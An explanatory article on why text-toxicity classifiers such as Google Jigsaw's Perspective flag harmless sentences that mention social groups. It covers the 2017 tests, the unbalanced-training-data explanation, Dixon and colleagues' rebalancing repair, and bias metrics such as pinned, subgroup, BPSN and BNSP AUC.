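# Why text classifiers flag harmless sentences that name social groups, such as "women and men"

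## How text classifiers score sentences and what a false positive is

"I am a gay man" and "Women and men attended the meeting" are harmless sentences, but software that screens text for abuse or prejudice sometimes marks sentences like these as harmful because they name a social group. Some sites delete comments that the software marks. Others hold them until a moderator has read them, or warn the writer before they go up.

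A text classifier is a program that scores a text for a label such as "toxic" or "sexist". A site flags the text if the score is above a threshold, and a harmless text flagged this way is a false positive. Identity terms are words that name social groups, such as "gay", "women" or "Muslim". For most of the past decade the standard classifier was Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service processed 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers including the New York Times used it for reader comments. Jigsaw is closing the service on 31 December 2026.

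### From labelled examples to a flag

Building a classifier starts with people's judgments. For *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) took 115,737 comments from the discussion pages of English Wikipedia and paid at least ten crowdworkers per comment to judge whether it contained a personal attack. Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to learn from, so the team took two thirds of its collection from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others. About 17% of those users' comments were attacks.

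These judgments become the target that the program learns to predict. If seven of ten annotators saw an attack, the target for that comment is 0.7, or 1 if the developers use the majority vote.

The program also has to turn each comment into numbers. In the simplest design every word, or every short run of letters, has a value that reflects how often it occurs in the comment. Training then finds a weight for each of them, so that the weighted sum comes out high for attacks and low for everything else. A common method, logistic regression, squeezes that sum into a score between 0 and 1:

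score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here the x's are the word values, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a model of this type to find sexist tweets and published some of its weights in *Call me sexist, but*. "Girl" had a weight of +2.94 and "man" +2.05, while "love" had −1.28 and "people" −1.11. If a tweet scores 0.30 and someone adds the word "man" with a word value of 0.5, the sum z rises by about 1, whatever the tweet says about the man, and the score goes up to 0.54.

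A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with several layers of them, so the effect of a word can vary with the words around it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues describe a network of this kind trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. It could learn that "gay" is an insult in one comment and a plain self-description in the next, but only if the training examples require that distinction.

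A score of 0.8 means different things in different classifiers. If a classifier was trained to predict the share of annotators who would see an attack in a sentence, 0.8 means it predicts that 80% of them would. Perspective's scores can't be read this way, according to Hartmann and colleagues. Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic and half non-toxic, unlike any real comment section. A higher score also does not mean that the abuse is more severe.

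Someone then has to pick the threshold. Wulczyn and colleagues set theirs at 0.425, where false alarms and missed attacks were about equal in number. Coral's Talk, a comment system for news sites, defaults to 0.8 and lets each site change it. Researchers using Perspective have often chosen thresholds such as 0.7, frequently without reporting the choice. A sentence can therefore get the same score on two sites and be flagged on only one.

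Finally, the site decides how to use the result. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* suggests giving feedback to commenters, helping moderators review comments and letting readers filter what they see. Classifiers are also used outside comment sections. Google and DeepMind, for example, have used Perspective to remove text it scored as toxic from the data they use to train language models.

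### Toxicity, hate speech, sexism and stereotypes

Whether a flag is a mistake depends on the label, and the common labels overlap less than people tend to assume.

Perspective's main label is toxicity, defined as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that would probably drive someone out of a discussion. This definition is loose and depends on how the comment affects the reader. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the public wording requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make someone leave, while the instructions to annotators accepted either.

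*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group, or targets people for belonging to one. Protected groups are those based on characteristics such as race, religion, disability, sex and sexual orientation. "Artists are parasites to our society" is rude enough to count as toxic, but it is not hate speech, because artists are not a protected group.

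Samory and colleagues start from a dictionary definition of sexism as "prejudice, stereotyping, or discrimination, typically against women, on the basis of sex". They then separate what a message asserts from how it is phrased, since "Men are better leaders than women" is sexist without containing a rude word, and "Are you fucking stupid?" is rude but not sexist. When they used Perspective's toxicity score to detect sexism in tweets, it did worse than every other method they tried, including a crude rule that labeled any tweet with a gendered word sexist. The toxicity score picked up aggressive phrasing and tended to miss sexism in a neutral or friendly tone.

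A stereotype doesn't have to be hostile. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) defines it as a recurrent, socially constructed association that ascribes fixed characteristics to people because of their group. One of the paper's examples, "Asian people are good at math", sounds like a compliment. A stereotype detector is right to flag this sentence, but a hate speech filter that flags it has produced a false positive.

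"Women and men attended the meeting" makes no general claim about either group, so flagging it is an error under any of these labels. But the sentence mentions two groups together, and a stereotype detector may learn to treat such wording as a warning sign.

People also disagree about the labels. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments they rated. Definitions vary between projects too. Samory and colleagues gave new annotators a more careful codebook and 678 tweets that an earlier project had labelled sexist. A majority of annotators found only 278 of them sexist. Relabelling like this could turn many of a classifier's correct flags into false positives, even if its scores stayed the same.

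This limits how much we can conclude from a false positive count on everyday comments, but it is much less of a problem for short, plain sentences. HateCheck contains 3,901 of these, some hateful and some harmless, and five annotators judged each one. In 99.4% of cases, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. "I am a gay man" is a sentence of this kind, and flagging it is clearly wrong.

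### Counting the errors

At a given threshold, a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that it flags, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Suppose a site has 1,000 comments, of which 100 are harmful. That is close to the proportion in Dixon and colleagues' Wikipedia test data, where annotators labelled 9.6% of comments toxic.

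| Comments | Harmless | Harmless but flagged | FPR | Harmful | Harmful but missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention a social group | 60 | 18 | 30% | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| Mention no group | 840 | 42 | 5% | 75 | 18 | 24% |
| All | 900 | 60 | 6.7% | 100 | 20 | 20% |

The site's owner, looking at the bottom row, sees an FPR of 6.7% and may well be satisfied. But a harmless comment that mentions a group is six times as likely to get flagged as one that does not. The overall figure hides this because only 60 of the 900 harmless comments mention a group. Such a difference in error rates between texts with different identity terms is called identity-term bias. (The table uses a simpler split, between comments that mention some group and comments that mention none.)

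If identity terms push scores up, more harmless comments cross the threshold and fewer harmful ones stay below it, which would explain the low FNR in the first row. The owner could raise the threshold until the 30% false positive rate fell to a tolerable level, but the filter would then miss more abuse in both rows, including the second, where it already misses a quarter.

A moderator who read only the flagged comments would not notice that the classifier flags harmless comments more often when they mention a group. Of the 41 flagged comments that mention a group, 18 (44%) are harmless, compared with 42 of the other 99 (42%). To find the difference, the moderator would also have to count the harmless comments that the classifier did not flag.

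A low false positive rate (FPR) doesn't guarantee that most flags are right. The Wikipedia classifier of Wulczyn and colleagues had an FPR of 0.34%, but 37% of its flags were wrong because attacks are rare. Among 10,000 comments there might be 90 attacks, of which the classifier catches about 57. It also flags 0.34% of the 9,910 harmless comments, or about 34.

Both rates change with the threshold, so researchers often report AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on one. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful comments score 0.9 and 0.7, and two harmless ones score 0.8 and 0.3. The harmful comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model in *Ex Machina* reached about 0.97.

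AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can hide the fact that a group's harmless comments score too high. Dixon and colleagues show this with a simulation in which comments containing "short" score much higher than comments containing "tall" or "average", whether or not they are toxic. Within each of the three groups, toxic comments still mostly outrank harmless ones, and the AUC is 0.93. When all the comments are combined, the AUC falls to 0.79 because many harmless "short" comments outrank toxic comments from the other two groups. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) reports a similar pattern in Perspective's own model, which separated toxic from harmless examples well within every group, including groups whose harmless examples scored too high.

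### A biased score and an unfair use of it

Dixon and colleagues distinguish a gap in a model's error rates from the harm it can cause, which depends on how people use the scores. Every classifier is biased by design. A toxicity model, for example, is supposed to score toxic comments higher. A model has *unintended bias* if it performs better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. *Unfairness* is the harm that can follow when someone puts the model to use.

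Their example is a model that scores every comment containing the word "gay" above the threshold, whether or not the comment is toxic. If a site deletes every comment above the threshold, the bias is unfair to people who want to discuss subjects in which the word naturally comes up. On a second site, moderators read every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores. Comments containing "gay" are reviewed and published earlier, so other commenters have to wait longer. If a site reviews comments in batches and publishes each batch at once, the same bias may not affect any commenter.

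Dixon and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, argue for reducing bias in the model itself rather than leaving customers to deal with unfairness. Customers may use the same score in many different ways, and a less biased model should help with most of them. That seems right for a service like Perspective, whose maker could hardly supervise each site's moderation queue.

Their definition also concerns the words in a comment rather than the identity of its author, partly because developers usually have no demographic data on commenters. A straight person who writes about gay marriage can therefore trigger the same error as a gay person who writes about his own wedding, so error rates by identity term cannot, on their own, show who ends up silenced.

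Some people have much more reason than others to write sentences that name social groups, most obviously when they describe themselves. A filter that reacts to "gay" is more likely to flag a gay man who mentions that he is gay than a straight man who never needs to mention his sexuality.

Classifiers can also flag posts that report or answer abuse, because these posts often have to repeat it. For HateCheck, Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and several raised this problem. One described people "quoting someone, calling that person out" and the system picking up the quotation. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), on hate against disabled people, mentions disabled users who felt wronged after moderation penalised them for responding to trolls.

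People also discuss differences between groups. A researcher might report figures on pay, or a doctor might explain that an illness looks different in women and men. Samory and colleagues give "women are usually not as tall as men" as a harmless rewrite of a sexist sentence about intelligence. The two sentences differ by one word, and a detector that reacts to the comparison itself will flag both.

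A classifier can flag too many harmless sentences about a group and still miss hate against it, although the low FNR in the invented table might suggest otherwise. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) calls the systematic flagging of harmless content over-moderation and the systematic passing of hateful content under-moderation. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective flags LGBTQIA+ content and reclaimed slurs too often, yet it also misses hate against marginalised groups, especially when the hate is implicit and contains no telltale word.

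Simply exempting the affected kinds of speech also has a drawback. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) argues for teaching classifiers the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them, but warns that a filter that exempts replies to hate may let through harassment that takes the form of a reply.

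## The 2017 tests of Perspective and the explanation from unbalanced training data

Google and Jigsaw released Perspective on 23 February 2017. Google wrote in its announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, that the software had learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. The New York Times was already testing it. Moderators there read all of the roughly 11,000 comments submitted each day before publication, so the paper could open only a tenth of its articles to comments.

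Perspective's website let anyone type a sentence and see its score. When a reporter for Fortune (2017) tried it at the launch, well-known slurs scored close to 100%, but "nice work, libtard" scored only 4%.

In August 2017, Wired magazine published a map of online toxicity in the United States, based on Perspective's scores for 92 million comments from sites that run the Disqus comment system. Vermont ranked as the most toxic state. To find out what the software counted as toxic, Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian and former director of operations at the discussion site MetaFilter, typed in sentences in which people describe themselves. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) made her results widely known. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, and "I am a man" had the lowest score.

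Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list scores from that month. Ten of them fit into a grid:

| "I am a …" | no other term | gay | white | black | gay black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| woman | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

All ten sentences are harmless. A site with a threshold of 0.8, the default in Coral's Talk, would have flagged three of them.

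White men were affected too, since "I am a white man" scored higher than "I am a gay man". Sentences with nearly the same meaning also got different scores, with 0.51 for "I am a lesbian" and 0.66 for "I am a gay woman". The effects of the words don't simply add up. In a classifier that sums word weights, adding "gay" would raise the sum z by the same amount in every sentence. Here it raises z by about 1.7 in "I am a man" but only about 0.1 in "I am a black man".

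Engadget's reporter tried other sentences and got 89% for "I am a black sex worker" and 95% for "People will die if they kill Obamacare". The second names no social group, so identity terms were not the only thing that could raise a harmless sentence's score. Motherboard's *Google's Anti-Bullying AI Mistakes Civility for Decency* (2017) found that swearing could too. "This is awesome" scored 3%, while "This is fucking awesome" scored 98%. "Women are not as smart as men" scored 4%, about a tenth of the score for "I am a woman".

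West thought the errors might undermine Wired's map. She told Vermont Public's *Making Sense Of Data In The News* (2017) that talking about gay people is different from fighting about them, and that Vermonters might discuss social justice more than their neighbours in New Hampshire. Outsiders could not check this because Wired refused to release its data.

Jigsaw did not dispute the scores. A spokesperson told Engadget that Perspective was a work in progress and that "we expect to encounter false positives as the tool's machine learning improves". *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) quotes a second statement, which promised that the technology would "naturally improve over time". An unnamed person familiar with Jigsaw explained the scores to Roberts, saying that comments with phrases like "I am a gay black woman" were very likely to contain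 swear words or other offensive language, and that the software had learned from such comments.

### Later probes: disability and other languages

Two years later, researchers at Google found similar scores for sentences about disability. Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues, in *Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2019), gave Perspective pairs of sentences like these:

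| Person or people mentioned | "I am …" | "I will fight for …" |
|---|---|---|
| with mental illness | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| deaf | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| blind | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| no description | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| tall | 0.03 | not reported |

In a larger test, they collected ordinary English sentences containing "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each of 56 phrases, most of them for disabled people. The toxicity score rose by an average of 0.01 for phrases that disability organisations recommend and 0.06 for phrases they advise against, such as "a sight-deficient person".

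Some kinds of disability shift the score by more than those averages, but the averages are still much smaller than the increase of 0.36 from "I am a person" to "I am a deaf person". The bias seems to be strongest in short, bare sentences, so we should not read 0.44 as the typical score of a comment that mentions deafness. But people do write such sentences when they introduce themselves.

The campaign group AlgorithmWatch tested 198 phrases in English, French and German. Its *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reports a score of 32% for "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" and 3% for the same sentence with "French man". A comment ending "This is my story, as a gay man" scored 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. AlgorithmWatch attributed the differences between languages to different training data, which is plausible,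 but Google did not answer its detailed questions.

Some of the German figure probably reflects a general tendency of Perspective to score German text higher than English, whatever the subject. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023), in *Toxic Bias*, machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and ran both versions through Perspective. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. In a sample of 10,000 tweets, the German version typically scored 0.085 higher than its translation. A shift of that size seems too small to turn 30% into 71%, although it could vary along the scale. AlgorithmWatch also found that German had the largest differences between adjectives, which a general shift would not produce.

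Perspective also flagged single words. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes a test on 2,671 words from television news transcripts. Perspective tended to label "gay", "Muslim", "women" and "feminism" as toxic, along with words about violence such as "shooting".

Nobody can repeat most of these tests exactly, because Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time and did not always announce it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored about 99,000 text fragments that other researchers had put through the service by 2020. The number with a toxicity score above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Fragments containing "black" or "white" were prominent among those that dropped below 0.5, which suggests that Jigsaw had reduced the problem by then. The older version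 could be crude enough to give a score of 0.87 to a fragment saying that Semen Padang is an Indonesian football club, which the newer version scored at 0.01.

### Why the word "gay" predicted toxicity

In a 2018 paper, Dixon and colleagues measured what Roberts's source had described. They counted how often identity terms appeared in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. They did not examine Perspective's full training data, which is proprietary.

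Bayes' rule turns those two figures into the one that matters to a classifier, the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic. It also needs the overall share of toxic comments. This was 9.6% in the team's test set, which came from the same collection:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

About 640 of the 127,820 comments contained the word "gay", of which about 370 were toxic and 270 harmless. A program with no other information about a comment should therefore estimate a 58% chance of toxicity if the word is present, compared with 9.6% for a comment picked at random. This estimate is correct for those talk pages, but wrong when the program applies it to a man's statement that he is gay.

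The same calculation for other terms gives very different results. The published frequencies are rounded, so the last column is rough:

| Term | Found in this share of toxic comments | Found in this share of all comments | Implied toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
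| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The explanation fits "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" well, but not "black". Comments containing "black" were hardly more toxic than the rest, yet "I am a black man" scored 0.80 in August 2017, well above "I am a gay man". One possible reason is that "black" often describes things like cars or cats, so the count for the word alone is a poor guide to comments about black people. Another is that Perspective also learned from other sites, including the New York Times, where the proportions may have been different.

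ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* blamed word vectors instead. These are lists of numbers that represent a word based on the words that appear near it in a large body of text, and developers often build classifiers on them. The blog had found that popular sets of vectors placed words about black people, Mexicans and Islam close to negative words. A classifier built on such vectors could be biased before it was trained on any labelled comments. Hutchinson and colleagues later found something similar in BERT, a Google language model that fills in missing words. About 15% of its suggestions for "a person without a disability is …" were negative, and the share was higher for most phrases that named a disability.

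Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, part of a course for programmers, largely rules out prejudiced annotators as another possible cause. Jigsaw had checked the annotators' labels before the launch, and it audited the data again after the complaints. It found that most comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labeled toxic and that these labels were correct. The data had too few harmless comments with the same terms. In the Wikipedia figures above, "gay" is the only term for which more than half of the comments are toxic, so "most" must refer to a different dataset or be used loosely. Google was also checking its own work. Conversation AI's *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, from the research project behind Perspective, admits that bias among annotators is hard to detect because developers usually know little about them.

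### Why the network did not use the context

Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional neural network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, so it could in principle have taken the context of "gay" into account. The skewed counts alone don't fully explain why it didn't.

The rest of the explanation is that the network learns only from its errors. The training program compares the network's scores with the annotators' labels and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. To learn that "gay" is harmless in a self-description, the network has to score such sentences too high and be corrected often enough. Dixon and colleagues write that without enough examples, it has "no error signal that would require these distinctions".

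The 270 or so harmless comments with "gay" could have supplied that signal, but they were few, and most were probably not self-descriptions, since talk pages are for discussing articles. If a harmless comment also contains words like "source" and "paragraph", the network can lower the comment's score by relying on those words, and "gay" keeps its high weight. "I am a gay man" contains no such words, so its score depends almost entirely on the identity term.

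The network's sensitivity to length made this worse. Toxic comments on Wikipedia tended to be short, so the network gave short texts slightly higher toxicity scores. Many of the self-descriptions that people tested in 2017, such as "I am a gay man", were short and contained the word "gay", so both effects raised their scores.

### Adding harmless text

If a lack of harmless examples causes the error, adding some should reduce it. Harmless comments that mention gay or Muslim people were scarce, so instead of paying people to find and label some, Dixon and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed that these were harmless. They had 1,000 of the passages labelled to check this, and 99.5% were non-toxic.

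For each term with a marked imbalance, they added passages until the toxic share of texts with that term matched the share in the whole collection. They did this separately for each range of lengths, because otherwise short texts with "gay" could have stayed mostly toxic while long ones lowered the overall share. They added 4,620 passages in total, and the frequencies in the table imply that "gay" alone needed about 3,200 of them.

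They then compared three versions of the network. The baseline had only the original comments. The repaired version also had the 4,620 chosen passages, and a control had 4,620 randomly picked passages instead, to check whether any extra Wikipedia text would help. The team trained each version ten times because results vary from run to run.

One test set consisted of ordinary talk-page comments. The other was a template test of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with frames such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]". These are the mean AUCs, together with the spread of the error rates across terms:

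| | Baseline | Random passages | Balanced passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Spread of false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Spread of false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |

The repair barely worsened the network's performance on ordinary comments. On the templates, the network originally had an AUC of 0.952, which means that it put 4.8% of the pairs in the wrong order. The repair reduced these errors by about a sixth, to 4.0%. Adding random passages instead made performance slightly worse. This comparison is the best evidence for the explanation from unbalanced data, since the network's design stayed the same and only the balanced text helped.

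The repair mainly affected the error rates for individual terms, which AUC reveals little about. To measure the spread of these rates, the team added up the gaps between each term's error rate and the overall rate. The sums apparently cover all ten training runs, because they exceed 51, the maximum for one network with 51 terms and gaps of at most 1. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 10 after it.

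That is a substantial drop of 29%, but most of the unevenness remained. The gaps between the false negative rates also shrank, by 16%, even though the team had added only harmless text. So, at least on these sentences, the repair did not make the network much worse at spotting abuse of some groups than of others.

### What the repair left open

Jigsaw used the same approach on Perspective. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposes a standard information sheet for AI models, compares versions 1 and 5 of the service on template sentences. Version 1 did badly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly across terms. According to Perspective's sheet, the template sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments, and Jigsaw did not intend the service for fully automated moderation.

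*Conversation—AI*, a 2019 set of slides by the Jigsaw engineer Lucy Vasserman, lists false positives from a model without the repair, such as "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", which scored 0.82. The slides also compare Perspective's first version with its sixth, showing a clear improvement on the template test but mixed results on a large collection of real comments. Short comments had the worst bias before the repair, which brought them closer to the rest but did not remove the bias.

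Encyclopedia text may be part of the reason. A network can learn from Wikipedia articles that "gay" occurs in harmless prose, but those articles rarely contain first-person statements such as "I'm gay". *Fairness matters* (Hutchinson, 2018) describes how Google's Project Respect tried to fill that gap by asking LGBTIQ+ people to contribute statements about themselves, such as "I'm gay and I'm proud to be out", to an open collection that any developer could use.

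The larger weakness is that Dixon and colleagues wrote their list of 51 terms by hand. They list removing this step as future work. A term missing from the list gets no extra passages and no test. Including a term did not guarantee low scores either. The template test included both "deaf" and "blind", but Perspective still scored "I am a deaf person" at 0.44 in 2019. When Jiang and Vosoughi queried the service in 2020, it did better on the sentences that had caused the complaints but still produced false positives on tweets, especially those with harmless swearing.

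The team also hoped to depend less on single words, since "white" and "black" have many uses unrelated to people. The terms in its charts include "female" and "male" but not "women" or "men". Each of the example templates it published has a slot for only one group, so they don't test sentences that name two, such as "Women and men attended the meeting".

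## Measures of identity-term bias, 2018 to 2021

Developers usually test a classifier on comments held back from its training data. Such a test can miss identity-term bias because the held-back comments have the same skew as the training comments. In the Wikipedia collection, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a network that treats the word as a sign of toxicity will often be right about those comments. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) makes this argument about words for men and women, and builds a separate test set for that reason.

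### Template tests and equality differences

Dixon and colleagues avoided the skew by testing on 77,000 sentences, made by putting every identity term into the same toxic and harmless templates. If a classifier flags more of the harmless sentences with "gay" than with "Canadian", the term must be the cause, since the sentences are otherwise the same.

The team's measure of the spread in false positive rates (FPRs), which it used to judge its repair, is the false positive equality difference:

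false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPR of the term|, summed over all terms

Here is an invented test with 500 harmless sentences and three terms:

| Term | Harmless sentences | Flagged | FPR | Distance from 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Muslim | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Canadian | 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| All | 500 | 60 | 0.12 | total 0.27 |

A classifier that treats all terms alike gets 0. The false negative equality difference applies the same sum to harmful sentences that the classifier misses.

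We can't tell from the total of 0.27 which term has the problem. "Canadian" adds 0.07 to the total even though the classifier flags that term less than the others. Totals also grow with the number of terms, so we can't use them to compare tests that have different lists.

The threshold matters even more. Suppose the site raises it, and the classifier now flags 5 sentences with "gay", 2 with "Muslim" and 1 with "Canadian". The rates are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, the overall rate is 0.016, and the equality difference drops from 0.27 to about 0.05, even though the scores have not changed. In relative terms the bias is worse, since a harmless sentence with "gay" was six times as likely to be flagged as one with "Canadian" and is now ten times as likely. The equality difference would be 0 if the threshold were so low that the classifier flagged everything.

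Dixon and colleagues used the threshold at which each network's false positive and false negative rates were equal on ordinary comments. That is a sensible way to compare networks, but it gives little information about how they would perform on a site that uses a threshold of 0.8.

The result also depends on the wording of the frames. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded five frames from a later version of this test in 43 ways that kept the meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [term]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [term]". For a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments, the false positive equality difference fell from 7.69 to 5.78, while the false negative equality difference rose from 1.22 to 2.77. The "[name] is a" frame alone produced about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences.

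### Pinned AUC

AUC needs no threshold, but it can hide the bias. Dixon and colleagues simulated inflated scores for comments containing "short" and found an AUC of 0.93 within each group but 0.79 for the combined data. The lower combined AUC indicates a problem but doesn't identify the word responsible.

Their solution was pinned AUC. For "short", this is the AUC computed on the comments containing "short" plus an equal number of comments drawn from the whole collection. The mixture allows harmless "short" comments to be ranked against toxic comments about other people, which they often outrank. The pinned AUC is 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for each of the other two words.

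The team also added up the distances between each term's pinned AUC and the combined AUC. This sum fell from 6.37 to 4.07 after they repaired the Wikipedia network. In the simulation, however, the affected word, "short", adds nothing to the sum because its pinned AUC equals the combined AUC of 0.79, while the two unaffected words add 0.05 each. The individual values are therefore more useful than the sum.

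A year later, the same team found a more serious fault in pinned AUC. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) deleted a random half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test and scored the rest with the first version of Perspective. Over 100 repetitions, the average pinned AUC for "gay" was 0.91, up from 0.87 on the full test, so the unchanged classifier seemed less biased.

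Pinned AUC is a weighted average of four AUCs. Each is computed on pairs of one harmless and one harmful comment, and the four differ in whether each comment comes from the group or from the general sample. Over-flagging shows up in the pairs with a harmless comment from the group and a harmful one from the general sample. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless comments, these pairs make up 25% of the total. After the deletion they make up only about 17%, so the classifier's worst errors carry less weight in the average.

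Real comments are rarely balanced. Pinned AUC therefore tends to understate bias against groups that people often attack, because a large share of the comments about them is harmful.

### Subgroup, BPSN and BNSP AUC

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, by members of the same team, replaces the weighted average with three separate AUCs. It uses "background" to mean comments that do not mention the group.

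- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmful comments from the background with harmless comments that mention the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments from the background with harmful comments that mention the group.

"Positive" here means harmful. A low BPSN AUC is the sign of over-flagging, and a low BNSP AUC is the sign of missed abuse. An invented ranking of eight comments shows the difference:

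| Score | Comment | Mentions gay people | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | a threat against gay people | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | an insult against gay people | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | a crude insult against another commenter | no | yes |
| 0.70 | "I am a gay man" | yes | no |
| 0.60 | "My brother is gay" | yes | no |
| 0.55 | a milder insult against another commenter | no | yes |
| 0.20 | "See you on Tuesday" | no | no |
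| 0.10 | "Thanks for the link" | no | no |

Both harmful comments about gay people score higher than both harmless ones, so the subgroup AUC is 1. They also score higher than the two harmless background comments, so the BNSP AUC is 1. The BPSN AUC compares the insults at 0.80 and 0.55 with the harmless comments at 0.70 and 0.60. The stronger insult scores higher than both harmless comments, but the milder one scores lower than both, so two of the four pairs are ranked correctly and the AUC is 0.5. Any threshold low enough to catch the milder insult also flags "I am a gay man".

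Perspective's first version showed this pattern on the template sentences:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BNSP AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| black | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| female | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than guessing. A harmless sentence with "homosexual" usually scored higher than a toxic sentence about someone else.

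None of the three AUCs changes when a group's scores are too high, as long as harmful comments still rank above harmless ones. The same paper therefore adds the average equality gap. For harmless texts, this is the probability that a text about the group scores higher than a background text, minus 0.5, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the maximum. For "black" the gap rose from 0.26 in version 1 to 0.32 in version 6, despite an almost perfect BPSN AUC. In version 6, a harmless sentence with "black" therefore outscored a harmless background sentence about 82% of the time. A site would notice this with a low threshold but might never notice it with a high one.

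*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) averages the AUCs over all terms, which makes methods easier to compare but can hide the worst cases. For the twenty terms on which Perspective did worst, version 1 has a mean BPSN AUC of about 0.93, even though its AUC for "homosexual" is 0.43.

Training that raises BPSN AUC can introduce new errors. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, tried two training methods that raised it for all eight groups tested. With both methods, however, 1.5% to 4.3% of the harmless comments about white, Muslim and gay people received toxicity scores above 0.99. The original classifier gave none of these comments a score that high.

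### Civil Comments

To test the new measures on real writing, the Jigsaw team released a large collection now known as Civil Comments. Crowdworkers rated about 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity. For 450,000 of them, crowdworkers also identified which genders, religions, ethnic groups, sexual orientations and disabilities the comment referred to. Raters can recognise references to groups that a search for identity terms would miss, such as "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in ...".

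| Comments that mention | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| anyone or no one (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

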